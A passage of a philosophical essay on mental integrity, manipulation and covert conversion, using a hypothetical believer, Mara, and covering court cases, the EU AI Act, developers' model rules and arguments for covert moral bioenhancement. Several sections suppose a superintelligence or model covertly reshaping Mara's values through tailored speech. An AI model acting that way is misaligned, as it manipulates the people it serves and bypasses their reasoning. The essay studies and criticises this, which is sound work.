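Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, replies that a right to integrity protects a boundary that keeps a system integrated, whether that system is a mind, a body, a territory or data. This boundary doesn't coincide with those that define our rights over our bodies, selves or lives, and crossing it without consent isn't always a trespass. Visitors cross a country's border every day without threatening its unity, and most conversation may be equally harmless to the unity of a mind. Aas admits that specifying the right fully would take much more work. One difficulty is that the drugged Mara's values may fit together very well, perhaps better than her old ones did. To show that the drug damaged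 her integrity, Aas would probably have to say that a mind should hold itself together by its own processes, and we would then need to know which processes are its own.

### Influence that bypasses reasoning

In his 2026 book *Protecting Minds*, Douglas limits the right according to how an influence works, and adds an argument from self-ownership to the one from cases. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), he thinks the right protects us against actions that significantly alter our mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. These include secret changes to the brain and some psychological methods, such as subliminal images and the loot boxes in computer games. A loot box contains a random prize, and random rewards can condition a player to keep opening boxes whether or not there is any reason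 to. The colleague's argument works differently, because if it were bad, Mara might notice and keep her faith.

The word "significantly" excludes trivial cases, such as wearing cologne on a date. Cassinadri adds that the case would not be trivial if a chemist made a perfume that caused everyone to fall in love with him. Douglas suggests judging significance by how many mental states change, how central they are, how much they change and for how long. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel reply that the threshold is still unclear, which is a problem for anyone drafting a law about loot boxes. Mara's case doesn't depend on the exact threshold, because a lasting change in her deepest values is significant by any of these measures.

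It is harder to say what counts as bypassing someone's reasoning. Douglas wonders whether a frown or a pointed question gives a person a reason, and whether she must recognise the reason or only respond in a way that tracks it. Neil Levy discusses a difficult case in *Nudges in a post-truth world*. People sometimes hold their views more firmly when a source they dislike gives them evidence against those views, so a communicator might choose a source that won't provoke them. The audience never deliberates about this choice, but it makes them respond better to the evidence. A right against every influence that people don't consciously weigh would forbid this one. Douglas's 2026 wording seems better here, because the process as a whole is still sensitive to reasons. Mara's acquaintance probably wouldn't infringe her right if he sent her a fair selection of reports, chosen from newspapers she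 trusted.

### Influence that also does harm

Another way to narrow the right is to require harm. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed in 2017 that an action threatens mental integrity only if it directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, lacks informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. Cassinadri drops the requirement of direct access but keeps the requirement of harm. In his version, the influence must bypass reasoning, lack consent, and cause either suffering or a loss of some mental capacity. Bypassing reasoning without causing harm infringes a different right, cognitive liberty, which is the right to control one's own mind. On this view, the barista who made Lucien's dreams gloomy and the housemate who made them less so both infringed his cognitive liberty, but only the barista infringed his mental integrity.

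The devout Mara and the drugged Mara would disagree about whether the drug harmed her. The drugged Mara isn't in pain and reasons as well as ever. But Cassinadri treats an inflicted change of character, values or preferences as a special kind of mental harm. On that view every unwanted conversion is harmful, so the requirement of harm doesn't exclude any of them. If he is wrong, the drugged Mara, who is content, can complain only that her cognitive liberty was violated.

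In *The mystery of mental integrity*, Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues count a technology as a threat to mental integrity only if it bypasses reasoning in ways that reliably alienate people from their own mental states. This fits a patient whose brain implant gives her moods she doesn't recognise as hers. But the definition handles Mara's case badly, because a drug that also makes her approve of her new values won't alienate her from them, and so would count as less of a threat the more thoroughly it worked.

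### The route into the brain

Ienca and Andorno's requirement of direct access reflects a distinction between direct and indirect influence that Bublitz and Merkel also draw. An indirect influence reaches the mind through the senses and is then processed psychologically. A direct influence, such as a drug or an electric current, reaches the brain without going through the senses. People can usually notice what they see and hear, think about it and resist it, but they have little control over a current. A right that covered only direct interference would also be relatively easy for courts to apply.

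Levy objects that our reasons to fear mind control by neuroscientists apply at least as strongly to techniques that already exist, and perhaps even more to new discoveries in psychology. This is a version of the parity argument, which holds that an influence from outside the head can be just as bad as one that acts inside it. *Against Strong Ethical Parity* agrees but points out that this only removes a reason for treating the two differently and doesn't tell us which influences are acceptable. To decide that, we have to look at how each one affects a person's thinking.

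Douglas (2022), in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, tests the defence that a nudge, such as placing salad at eye level, only replaces an existing influence with another of the same kind. He imagines a cafeteria that sprays a safe drug into the air, giving customers who inhale it a mild desire for the flavours that vegetables tend to have. He argues that if the defence shows that ordinary nudges are innocent, it shows that the spray is too. Most people think the spray is wrong, so they should look for a better defence of the salad. They might say that a customer who sees the salad can still decide she wants cake, but that defence relies on her control and not on the route the influence took.

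An influence can also reach the brain directly and still leave the person in control. Zohny and colleagues describe a device that records information from one brain and delivers it to another, where the recipient can examine it as though it had come through her senses. If Mara agreed to wear such a device and her colleague used it to send her his argument, he would reach her brain directly, but she could still reject his premises. So the route an influence takes is at best a rough guide to how much control a person has. It may be a reasonable guide for a criminal law that needs clear boundaries, but it is a poor account of what people owe each other.

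### A right against manipulation

Cass Sunstein proposed a different right in 2025, a right against manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he applies it to artificial intelligence, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge" (deliberately making something harder than necessary so that people give up). Social pressure and sludge needn't bypass anyone's reasoning. Someone who abandons a refund after filling in several forms, for example, may have sensibly decided that it isn't worth more of her time. Sunstein's right therefore seems to cover influence that Douglas's doesn't.

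Douglas doubts that manipulation is unified enough for there to be a single right against it, and he thinks any definition would be contentious. This is a serious problem for a general right, but less so for particular laws, since a legislature can forbid needlessly long cancellation forms without defining manipulation. In Mara's case, the advantage of Sunstein's right is that it clearly applies to the recruiting friend, who manipulated her on every account we considered.

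### When the conversion does no harm

If the drug did Mara nothing but good and she never found out about it, many rights theorists would say that she still has a complaint, because the man owed her a duty and broke it. An employer who keeps a worker's wages and invests them for her at a profit has made her richer, but he has still withheld her wages. Theorists who justify rights by the interests they protect can agree. As Douglas and Forsberg point out, a right can protect our autonomy because infringements tend to damage it, even if a particular one doesn't.

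Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, so they have trouble finding anything wrong with this conversion. They can condemn most covert conversions because most of them turn out badly. Douglas and Forsberg concede that this might be enough to explain why governments shouldn't tamper with people's minds. A consequentialist can even support a legal right, if enforcing it in every case does more good than letting people decide for themselves when to make exceptions. It is harder for her to say that this harmless conversion wronged Mara in particular. (She could say that running one's own mind is valuable in itself, but then the conversion wasn't harmless.)

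They disagree largely about how far to trust our reactions to stories like Lucien's. A consequentialist can say that we learned to object to secret tampering because it is usually dangerous, and that the feeling persists even when we are told it is safe this time. But she would have to explain away our reaction to the saline injection in the same way, and few people are willing to give up that objection.

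We can't settle the dispute by asking Mara. The drug made her a utilitarian, and utilitarians judge acts by their consequences, so she will probably say that a harmless act wrongs nobody and that she has no complaint against the man. Before the drug, she was devout and thought that a promise binds us even when breaking it would do more good, so she would have seen the complaint at once.

### Which routes infringe which right

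The table shows whether each route infringes Mara's right under five versions of it. She has consented only to the preaching.

| Route | Any change without consent | Bypassing reasoning | Bypassing reasoning and doing harm | Direct interference with the brain | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Sound argument | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| (b) Open preaching | No | No | No | No | No |
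| (c) Selected facts | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | No | Depends |
| (d) Recruiting friend | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| (e) Drug | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| (f) Prediction | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | Depends |

The broadest version of the right implies that the honest colleague infringed Mara's right and the preacher didn't, which is reason enough to reject it. The other four versions permit what both of them did. Using the drug infringes the right under all five versions, unless the right requires harm and a change of values doesn't count as harm.

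The acquaintance who sent Mara the selected facts probably didn't bypass her reasoning, since she weighed each report as evidence. If he left out reports that would have supported her faith, her complaint would fit a right against deception or manipulation better than a right to mental integrity.

Whether the recruiting friend violated Mara's mental integrity depends on what changed Mara's mind. If Mara took on the group's values because she loved her friend and wanted to be like her, the change may have had little to do with reasons. If the friendship only got her to meetings where she heard good arguments, her reasoning worked as it should. But her friend still deceived her about why they were friends, so Mara can have a serious complaint even though her friend respected her mental integrity.

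The superintelligence never touches Mara's brain, so a right against only direct interference does not protect her from it. Yet it may determine what she will value as reliably as the drug does. If it would have changed her values just as effectively had the reasons it gave her been bad, the only important difference from the drug is that it influenced her through speech.

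## Where law and AI developers' rules draw the line

Courts judged conversions like Mara's long before anyone proposed a right to mental integrity. Greece made proselytism a crime in 1938, under the dictator Ioannis Metaxas. As amended in 1939, the law covered any attempt to undermine the beliefs of someone of another religion by inducements, fraud, or taking advantage of the person's "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety".

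### The cantor's wife

In March 1986 Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness whom the Greek police arrested more than sixty times over the years, went with his wife to Georgia Kyriakaki's home in Crete. He said he brought good news, talked about pacifism and the Swedish politician Olof Palme, and then read out and explained passages of Scripture. Kyriakaki's husband, the cantor at a local Orthodox church, called the police, who arrived about fifteen minutes into the visit. An appeal court sentenced Kokkinakis to three months in prison and converted the sentence into a fine. Kyriakaki testified that the talk hadn't influenced her beliefs, but that she wouldn't have let the couple in if they had said they were Jehovah's Witnesses.

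In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to three that Greece had violated Kokkinakis's freedom of religion. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to change one's religion and to manifest it. The majority reasoned that this includes a right to try to convince one's neighbour, since the freedom to change religion would otherwise mean very little. They distinguished bearing Christian witness from improper proselytism, which they declined to define in general. Their examples, taken from a 1956 World Council of Churches report, were offering material or social advantages to win members, putting improper pressure on people in distress or need, and using violence or brainwashing. A state may punish such acts, but the Greek courts had only repeated the words of the statute, without showing what Kokkinakis had done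 that was improper.

They also said nothing about what Kokkinakis hid at the door. Kyriakaki knew that a stranger wanted to talk to her, but not why. Judge Martens, who thought no state should make proselytism a crime, called the concealment at worst "a trivial lie". Judges Foighel and Loizou dissented because they thought that teaching a religion requires openness and that Kokkinakis had got into the house on false pretexts. Each side seems partly right. Kyriakaki had a complaint about how he got in, because she would have refused if she had known why he was there. But once he was reading Scripture aloud in her home, she could tell that the visit was religious, and there is no evidence that she asked him to leave.

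Martens also argued that a state that must be neutral between religions has no standard for telling proper conversions from improper ones. Judge Pettiti agreed that the statute itself was unlawful, but would have allowed limits only where someone uses coercion or "manipulative techniques". This limit is sensible, but a court applying it would have to decide what counts as manipulation.

### Officers and airmen

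In *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of three Pentecostal air force officers who had tried to convert airmen and civilians. One airman, Kokkalis, recalled about thirty religious discussions with one officer and fifty with another. At first both officers hid that they weren't Orthodox. He said they were always polite, but their approaches bothered him. Another airman, Antoniadis, felt obliged to take part because the officers outranked him.

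This time the judges accepted the convictions for converting airmen, though not those for converting civilians. A civilian can usually walk away from a conversation about God, but a subordinate may find that difficult. An exchange that would be harmless elsewhere can therefore put him under pressure, even if the officer doesn't intend it. The judges did not base this reasoning on the officers' early concealment.

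The evidence hardest to assess came from a third airman, Kafkas, who did convert. He told the Greek appeal court that nobody had pressured him and that he had started the discussions himself. His father said the officers had exploited their rank. The Greek judges didn't believe Kafkas, and the judges in Strasbourg deferred to them, concluding that he must have felt constrained to some extent. A difference in rank is a good reason to treat a convert's approval with caution. But Kafkas said he first visited the Pentecostal church after leaving the air force, when the officers no longer had power over him, and that should count in favour of believing him.

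The reasoning about one of the civilians is also open to question. Anastassia Zounara sought the officers out because her husband had joined their church and her marriage was failing. They told her that the devil possessed her and her children. The judges saw no improper pressure, citing as evidence that she eventually broke off contact. Her break with them shows that she could resist the pressure, but not that the pressure was proper.

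The woman who befriended Mara has no rank over her, and Mara can stop seeing her at any time, so the woman looks more like the officers among civilians than the officers among airmen. The best-known earlier cases like hers come from California, where the courts considered whether the recruits could sue.

### Dinner with strangers

In January 1979 two friendly men approached David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, at a bus stop in San Francisco. They said they lived in a community of socially conscious people and invited him to dinner. When he asked whether they had a religious connection, they said no, but they were recruiting for the Unification Church, the movement led by Sun Myung Moon. That night Molko went with them to a farm, where exercise, lectures and discussions filled every day and a member of the group accompanied him everywhere. On his twelfth day, someone told him which church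 it was and explained that people who had heard bad stories about it wouldn't listen if they knew its name beforehand. He was angry, but he stayed, gave the Church $6,000 and became a member. Tracy Leal, who was 19, had a similar experience. She asked whether her hosts were "Moonies", and they denied it until her twenty-second day.

Molko and Leal left the Church only after deprogrammers hired by their parents abducted them and talked them out of their new faith. They then sued for fraud. For the purposes of the motion, the Church conceded that its recruiters had lied, but argued that both recruits knew the truth by the time they formally joined. Molko and Leal answered that the Church had brainwashed them before they learned the truth, so it came too late to help them.

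In the Supreme Court of California's *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), six of the seven judges held that a jury should hear this claim, without deciding whether it was true. The American constitution protects religious belief absolutely, but the majority treated recruitment by deception as conduct, which the law may regulate. They contrasted Molko with a novice who enters a monastery knowing what awaits her. They thought liability for fraud would be a light burden, since the Church could still preach in the street and worship as it liked. They rejected a stricter rule, proposed by the legal scholar Richard Delgado, under which proselytisers would need informed consent before attempting a conversion, because it would force religious groups to volunteer information about their teachings and way of life. A recruiter in California therefore must not deceive people about who she is, but she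 doesn't have to give them all the information a doctor would give a patient.

Leal also claimed that the Church had falsely imprisoned her, because she had come to believe that her family would be damned if she left. That claim failed, since the judges regarded threats of divine punishment as protected religious speech.

Judge Anderson, who dissented on the fraud claim, thought the recruits had stayed for the ordinary reasons that they liked the people and wanted to belong. Molko had threatened to hit a member who was following him and still doubted that Moon was the Messiah, which suggests he wasn't under the group's control. Anderson cited an argument that a deception doesn't matter if the convert can still affirm the faith after discovering it. This is a strong reply to the claim about brainwashing, but it doesn't clear the recruiters. Even if Molko later joined freely, he could still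 complain that the answer to his plain question at the bus stop had led him to spend twelve days on something he might have refused.

### Is "brainwashing" a sound concept?

The majority described brainwashing as forcible indoctrination in a controlled environment, which uses exhaustion, peer pressure and authority until people can no longer think independently. They called the concept controversial. Robert Lifton and Edgar Schein had argued in 1961 that such methods exist and work. Others thought brainwashing didn't exist, or worked only when combined with physical abuse or restraint.

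Psychologists were divided too. The American Psychological Association's *Molko Brief* supported the Church and argued, under one heading, that the theory of coercive persuasion conflicts with basic assumptions of the legal system. In March 1987 the association moved to withdraw its signature. It later explained that its reasons were procedural and that it had never rejected the brief as inaccurate, though people sometimes take the withdrawal as support for the theory. In *Kokkinakis*, Judge Martens cited a 1984 Dutch study that had found no evidence of such methods among new sects in the Netherlands. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*, a Californian appeal court later rejected a brainwashing claim against the Hare Krishnas because they hadn't physically restrained the young woman from leaving. A jury had awarded her family $32.5 million.

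The two sides disagree about whether isolation and exhaustion take away people's ability to leave or only make them want to stay. Molko's case doesn't settle this. Three days with the deprogrammers undid months of conversion, which might mean that the Church had never really persuaded him, or that captivity is very effective at changing beliefs. It is safer to ask whether anyone lied, kept the recruit from sleeping or stopped him from talking to his parents alone, because a court can investigate those methods without a theory of brainwashing.

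### An absolute right with unclear limits

To protect others, states may limit how people manifest their beliefs. But Article 9 of the European Convention and Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both protect the inner part of freedom of thought, and on the dominant reading no state may interfere with that part, even for public safety. The Covenant also forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief of her choice.

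In *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022) write that freedom of thought rules out forcing people to reveal their thoughts, punishing them for what they think, and impermissibly altering their thoughts. They draw on a 2021 report by Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief. Shaheed named the re-education of political prisoners and non-consensual conversion practices among the possible violations. He also distinguished coercion, modification and manipulation as ways of interfering with thought. The drug in Mara's water would presumably count as modification, and the false friendship as manipulation.

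The right is absolute, but it protects only against *impermissible* alteration, so its scope depends on which alterations are permissible. The drafters of the Covenant agreed that ordinary persuasion was. For guidance on other cases, Ligthart and colleagues point to the examples in *Kokkinakis*, such as pressure on people in distress, but those examples don't cover a machine that persuades through well-chosen sentences.

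Lawyers also disagree about what a "thought" is. Some would protect only political and social thought, or views that strongly affect how a person lives. Shaheed and the UN Human Rights Committee would protect thoughts on all matters. Mara's ethic strongly affects how she lives, so there is a good case for protecting it even on a fairly narrow reading. The broad reading creates a problem in psychiatry. If the right is also absolute, doctors may never give antipsychotic drugs to unwilling patients, because the drugs are meant to change the patients' delusions.

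Bublitz has therefore suggested an exception for patients who can't decide for themselves. The treatment must restore their ability to think, serve their medical interests, do more good than harm and be the least invasive option. It must not imprint moral, political or other values. The exception would not allow anyone to convert Mara, because she can decide for herself and the drug changes her values.

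A further limit is that human rights treaties primarily bind states. If a government drugged Mara, she could complain that it had violated her freedom of thought, but if a private person or company did it, she would have to rely on ordinary criminal and civil law or argue that the state had failed to protect her.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act applies directly to companies, and Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain manipulative AI systems. The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on manipulative systems covers only those that meet all of its conditions. The table applies these conditions to a superintelligence that covertly makes Mara a utilitarian and does her no other harm.

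| Condition | What it requires | Is it met in Mara's case? |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Probably, if the machine hides its method and would have used bad reasons just as readily |
| Distorted behaviour | The objective or the effect of materially distorting what a person or group does | Yes, once she acts on her new values |
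| Impaired decision | An appreciably weaker ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something she otherwise wouldn't have | Arguable, since she may be well informed about everything except the machine |
| Significant harm | Harm to that person or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it | No |

The European Commission's first draft of the Act covered only subliminal techniques. It would not have covered this machine, because Mara hears every sentence. The European Parliament had the words about manipulation and deception added.

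The Act concerns behaviour and decisions and doesn't mention values. It can still apply when someone's values are changed, since new values soon lead to new decisions. But a conversion that never affected what Mara did would fall outside the ban, however completely it changed what she cared about.

Commentators disagree about whether the ban requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says that it requires an intent to harm, and concludes that covert influence without such an intent may be permitted. The law firm Stevens & Bolton and the Future of Privacy Forum say that the ban can apply even if no human intended to manipulate anyone. The ban's wording supports this second reading, because an "effect" is enough. Stevens & Bolton add that authorities will ask whether the system would impair the decisions of an average member of the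 group it targets. This test is hard to apply to a machine that tailors its sentences to Mara alone, because those sentences might not sway the average churchgoer.

Whether Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a covert change of values depends on the requirement of harm. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) include physical, psychological, financial and economic harms. One of their examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission doesn't expect it to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of stopping is temporary and the health benefit is large. By the same reasoning, a covert but harmless change of values would probably be lawful.

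Mara's conversion might not stay harmless, since she could lose her parish and give away her savings. When she was devout, she would have called both serious harms, but after converting she may consider the money well spent. The guidelines don't settle which view an authority should accept.

Other European laws, such as those on data protection and consumer fraud, might still help her. Article 50 of the AI Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. This reveals that there is an influence, but may not reveal its aim or method.

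### What developers tell their models

AI companies also write rules for their own models, and these don't depend on proof of harm. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under it, Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass people's rational agency, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude also must not create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. These rules would allow Claude to tell the preacher's true stories but not to send Mara a misleading selection of facts.

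Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This resembles the disclosure test we applied to Mara's converters, but it depends on the influencer's comfort rather than on whether the target would object. An influencer who is certain of doing good may be comfortable with disclosure. A model convinced that Mara would be better off as a utilitarian might willingly explain its whole plan to an engineer at Anthropic, and Mara would still be furious to learn of it. The test works better if the model imagines telling Mara about the plan.

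Anthropic doesn't include honesty among Claude's absolute constraints, but says it comes close. Its honesty rules apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts. If Mara asks Claude for the most one-sided case it can write for utilitarianism, Claude can write it without deceiving her, because she knows it is one-sided.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The versions published in 2025 forbid the assistant from ever steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. This rule would forbid the superintelligence's project if the project were the superintelligence's own idea. A separate rule covers other people's political agendas. It allows the assistant to write persuasive political material for a general audience, but not material designed to manipulate the views of a particular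 person or group.

These rules might leave a gap for Mara's acquaintance. Suppose he asks a chatbot to pick out the true news reports each month that are most likely to weaken a devout friend's faith. The chatbot never speaks to Mara and has no agenda of its own, and her faith isn't obviously a political view. Anthropic treats requests to help manipulate a third person as a question of avoiding harm, separate from Claude's own honesty, so Claude would have to judge how much the reports might harm her. If it misjudged, Mara couldn't sue Anthropic for breaking its own constitution, and she would probably never learn that a chatbot had chosen the reports she read.

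## Covert conversion for a good end

So far, the people who covertly converted Mara have had little excuse. They wanted another utilitarian, or they thought they were doing her a favour. The best argument for covert conversion starts from the worry that people with ordinary human values may one day destroy everything.

Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that human moral psychology suits small groups with simple tools, because people lived that way for most of their history. A few states can now wipe out life on Earth with nuclear weapons, and this century perhaps millions of people will acquire similar power through biological weapons and other technology. Harming people is also easier than helping them. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by ploughing into a crowd, but few will ever get the chance to save as many. Even if only a tiny fraction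 of humanity wants to cause harm on a huge scale, a large population will include some people who do.

Persson and Savulescu doubt that moral education can remove this danger, so they want research into moral bioenhancement. This means improving people's moral attitudes and motives by biological methods, such as a drug that strengthens altruism and the sense of justice. They deny that such a drug would make anyone less free. If free choices can have causes, the drug would leave people as free as those who are good by nature. If they can't, the drug can't fully determine people's free choices.

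In 2008 the two philosophers wrote that safe and effective enhancement should be compulsory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to take it. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (Gibson, 2020), they have since moved away from that position. The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield went further than they had.

### The argument for secrecy

Crutchfield (2019), in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, defends a conditional claim, that if enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be covert. The argument runs as follows:

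1. "Ultimate harm", meaning the end of humanity or a condition so bad that life isn't worth living, would cost more than any measure that prevented it.
2. Suppose that moral bioenhancement is necessary to prevent ultimate harm, and that it is safe and effective. Then everyone ought to receive it.
3. A compulsory programme protects a whole population, as quarantine does. We should therefore judge it by the ethics of public health, which allow more restrictions on individuals than the ethics of treating a single patient.
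4. By those standards, the better programme is the one that better serves utility, liberty, equality, autonomy and several other values.
5. On balance, a covert programme serves them better than an open one.
6. So if the programme is compulsory, it ought to be covert.

In the open programme, children get the enhancement from a family doctor, who notes it in their records. In the covert one, they get it along with their vaccines, and nobody tells them or their parents. This hides the influence itself, along with its method and aim. Crutchfield also mentions delivery through the water supply and the ventilation of public buildings.

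He argues that the covert programme does better on utility because people can't avoid something they don't know about. In an open programme, some would claim religious exemptions and others would miss the appointment. Those who took the drug unwillingly would also suffer from knowing they had taken it. The covert programme does better on liberty because nobody has to fine, exclude or imprison people who refuse. It does better on equality because the rich can't avoid the drug by paying a fine.

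His claim about autonomy is more surprising. He thinks both programmes influence people from outside to the same degree, but that only people who know a drug gave them their values will find it hard to embrace those values as their own.

Crutchfield concedes that an open programme does better on transparency and solidarity, and perhaps on trust. He gives these values less weight because utility, liberty, equality and fairness have been more central in moral and political philosophy. This is a weak reason, because even if philosophers have written little about trust, it would matter a great deal to parents who learned that their government had been secretly medicating their children.

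### Zambrano's objections

Alexander Zambrano raised two objections, which Crutchfield restates and answers in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*. According to Zambrano, a public health measure may restrict liberty to prevent harm only if we can identify the specific harm and how it would come about, and have direct evidence that it is imminent or would be without the measure. Quarantine and vaccination against whooping cough meet these conditions. A programme to prevent "ultimate harm" meets none of them, because the term covers many possible disasters, which would happen in unknown ways at unknown times.

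Crutchfield grants this for the sake of argument but says the conditions are too strict. A tobacco tax aims to prevent cancers that are decades away and may never develop. Officials may recall a region's spinach before they know which farm is making people ill, or quarantine someone with a new disease before anyone understands how it spreads.

He is right about the tax and the spinach. But people lose only a little money or some spinach under those measures, everyone knows about them, and people can campaign against them with their values intact. We should ask for much better evidence before permanently changing what a whole population cares about. Zambrano's conditions fail as strict rules, but the more people stand to lose from a measure, the closer it should come to meeting them.

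Zambrano's other objection is that only people who know about the enhancement can examine their new values and resist them. Crutchfield replies that the open programme wouldn't work if people could resist the new values, so a fair comparison has to assume that they can't. Knowing about an influence often doesn't help people resist it anyway. For example, two squares of the same grey look different in frames of different shades, even to someone who knows that they match.

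This is a good reply about resisting the drug, but people who know about a programme can also refuse the appointment and accept the penalty, or vote against the government that introduced it. A critic writing in *Neuroethics* in 2023 similarly argues that people can dissent only from a programme they know about.

Zambrano also imagines an evil genius who secretly makes people's morals worse. If people's ignorance helps to make their new values authentic, then the victims' vicious desires are authentic too. Crutchfield accepts this conclusion. He says all our mental states have outside causes, as when a display at the front of a shop makes us want watermelon, so either none of our desires are authentic or those the drug causes can be as well.

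This argument ignores the difference between adding to someone's values and erasing them. A shopper who sees a watermelon display can still remember that she dislikes watermelon. Sally, whom psychologists turned into a killer overnight, had lost the values she would have used to object. And if not knowing what was done to her made someone more autonomous, we could often treat people better by hiding what we do to them. But a tenant whose landlord secretly reads his letters has no more privacy than a tenant who knows about it.

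### How much safer would secrecy make us?

The critic in *Neuroethics* agrees that a covert programme would probably reach more people, but asks how many more. In the summer of 2021, only about 3% of people in the UK refused a Covid vaccine. Disguising it as a flu vaccine would have reached them, but it could have caused a scandal that made many others refuse real flu vaccines. A covert enhancement programme would also need so many people to run it that somebody would probably reveal it. The critic adds that many people might be glad to know about an open programme, because they would like to be better parents or live in a less racist society.

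We can write the comparison as a formula. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe under the open programme and *q* the chance under the covert one. Let *H* be the harm a catastrophe would do, and *S* everything else that secrecy costs. The covert programme has the better expected outcome only if

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *S*

If *H* is as large as Crutchfield thinks, *p* needs to be only slightly larger than *q*, which is why he can compare the dishonesty to a white lie. But *q* has to include the chance that the secret comes out and the resulting unrest makes a catastrophe more likely. Crutchfield himself says that disclosure could destabilise a society. If *q* is even slightly larger than *p*, an enormous *H* makes secrecy far worse than openness. The result therefore depends mainly on whether *p* or *q* is larger, which nobody knows. The critic remains undecided between the programmes and asks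 for surveys of how people would react, estimates of the extra risk from openness, and a better account of authenticity.

The assumption that the enhancement is safe and effective looks weaker still. Crutchfield says the technology is at best in its early stages. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that more empathy may make people treat their own group better but retaliate more harshly against outsiders. Making that change before an international crisis would be dangerous.

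Enhancement also may not have to be compulsory. Gibson argues that behaviour can spread like an infection, as researchers have found with rudeness at work. If enough people volunteered for enhancement, the rest might pick up better habits from them, much as unvaccinated people benefit from herd immunity. This idea is speculative, as is the compulsory programme it would replace. Gibson admits that nobody knows how many volunteers it would take, and that police would still have to deal with the remaining fanatics.

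The narrow claim that remains is that fewer people would escape a covert programme than an open one. This supports secrecy only if compulsion is right in the first place. In his 2019 article, Crutchfield allows that readers who find covert enhancement unacceptable can conclude that enhancement shouldn't be compulsory either. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), he drops this condition and argues that enhancement should be both compulsory and covert, which is harder to defend than the conditional claim.

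### A pill that changes what you love

A consequentialist thinks it can be right to covertly change someone's values without their consent if this does enough good, even when there is no catastrophe to prevent.

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson, the narrator is married to Sam, committed to family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these desires and leave only a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires would be so much easier to satisfy that the narrator would get more satisfaction over a lifetime. If a good life consists in having one's desires satisfied, the narrator should take the pill. If the narrator refuses, a friend who slips it into the coffee is doing a kindness. (Sam will be heartbroken, but Sam can have a pill too.)

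John Rawls objected that theories like this turn us into "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty for a life with more satisfaction. Derek Parfit described an addictive drug that every morning gives you an intense desire for another injection. You always have a supply, and the injections are neither pleasant nor painful. You would satisfy thousands of strong desires, but it is hard to believe that your life would be any better.

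Both examples suggest that we benefit people by satisfying the desires they have, not by giving them new desires and satisfying those. A consequentialist can agree and still think it right to drug Mara, because a utilitarian Mara would give away money that saves the lives of children who already want to live.

Objecting that autonomy is valuable works only if Mara has a claim against covert conversion that still holds when violating it would do slightly more good. Otherwise, a consequentialist can add her autonomy to the total and find that the children's lives outweigh it.

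Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend a more limited kind of interference. They imagine a computer, the God Machine, that monitors everyone's mind. When somebody is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind without their noticing. It ignores petty theft, because they think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only when it prevents something worse. They add that a right to autonomy shouldn't include a right to commit atrocities. This is plausible for a would-be murderer, but it doesn't justify drugging Mara, who threatens nobody by being devout, or drugging most of the children in a covert programme.

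The machine also has to be trustworthy. *Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016) continues a long dispute with Persson and Savulescu over whether anything that prevents people from autonomously choosing to try to be good can count as moral enhancement. Harris has also asked who would regulate or challenge the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents, although the machine would stop members from deciding to permit the torture of innocent people. A covert enhancement programme couldn't have even this limited public oversight.

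Crutchfield's 2021 book starts from the claim that humans lack the cognitive and moral capacities to prevent disasters such as pandemics and climate change. But the people who chose everyone's new values would have the same defects. In his earlier article, he suggests that the administrators might keep the secret better if they were enhanced as well, but becoming more moral might equally lead one of them to tell the press.

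A converter can also have good values and be wrong about the facts. In "Beneficial Bloodsucking" (2025), Crutchfield and Blake Hereth argue that if eating meat is wrong, it is strongly pro tanto obligatory to promote alpha-gal syndrome, an allergy to red meat caused by tick bites. They say promoting it would prevent the world from becoming much worse, violate nobody's rights and promote virtue. Crutchfield described the paper as hypothetical and said he isn't a vegetarian, according to The College Fix (*Professors paper about spreading tick borne meat allergy in humans prompts backlash*). Koeder (2026, *Published today*) also takes it as a theoretical scenario, meant to highlight the cruelty of the meat industry.

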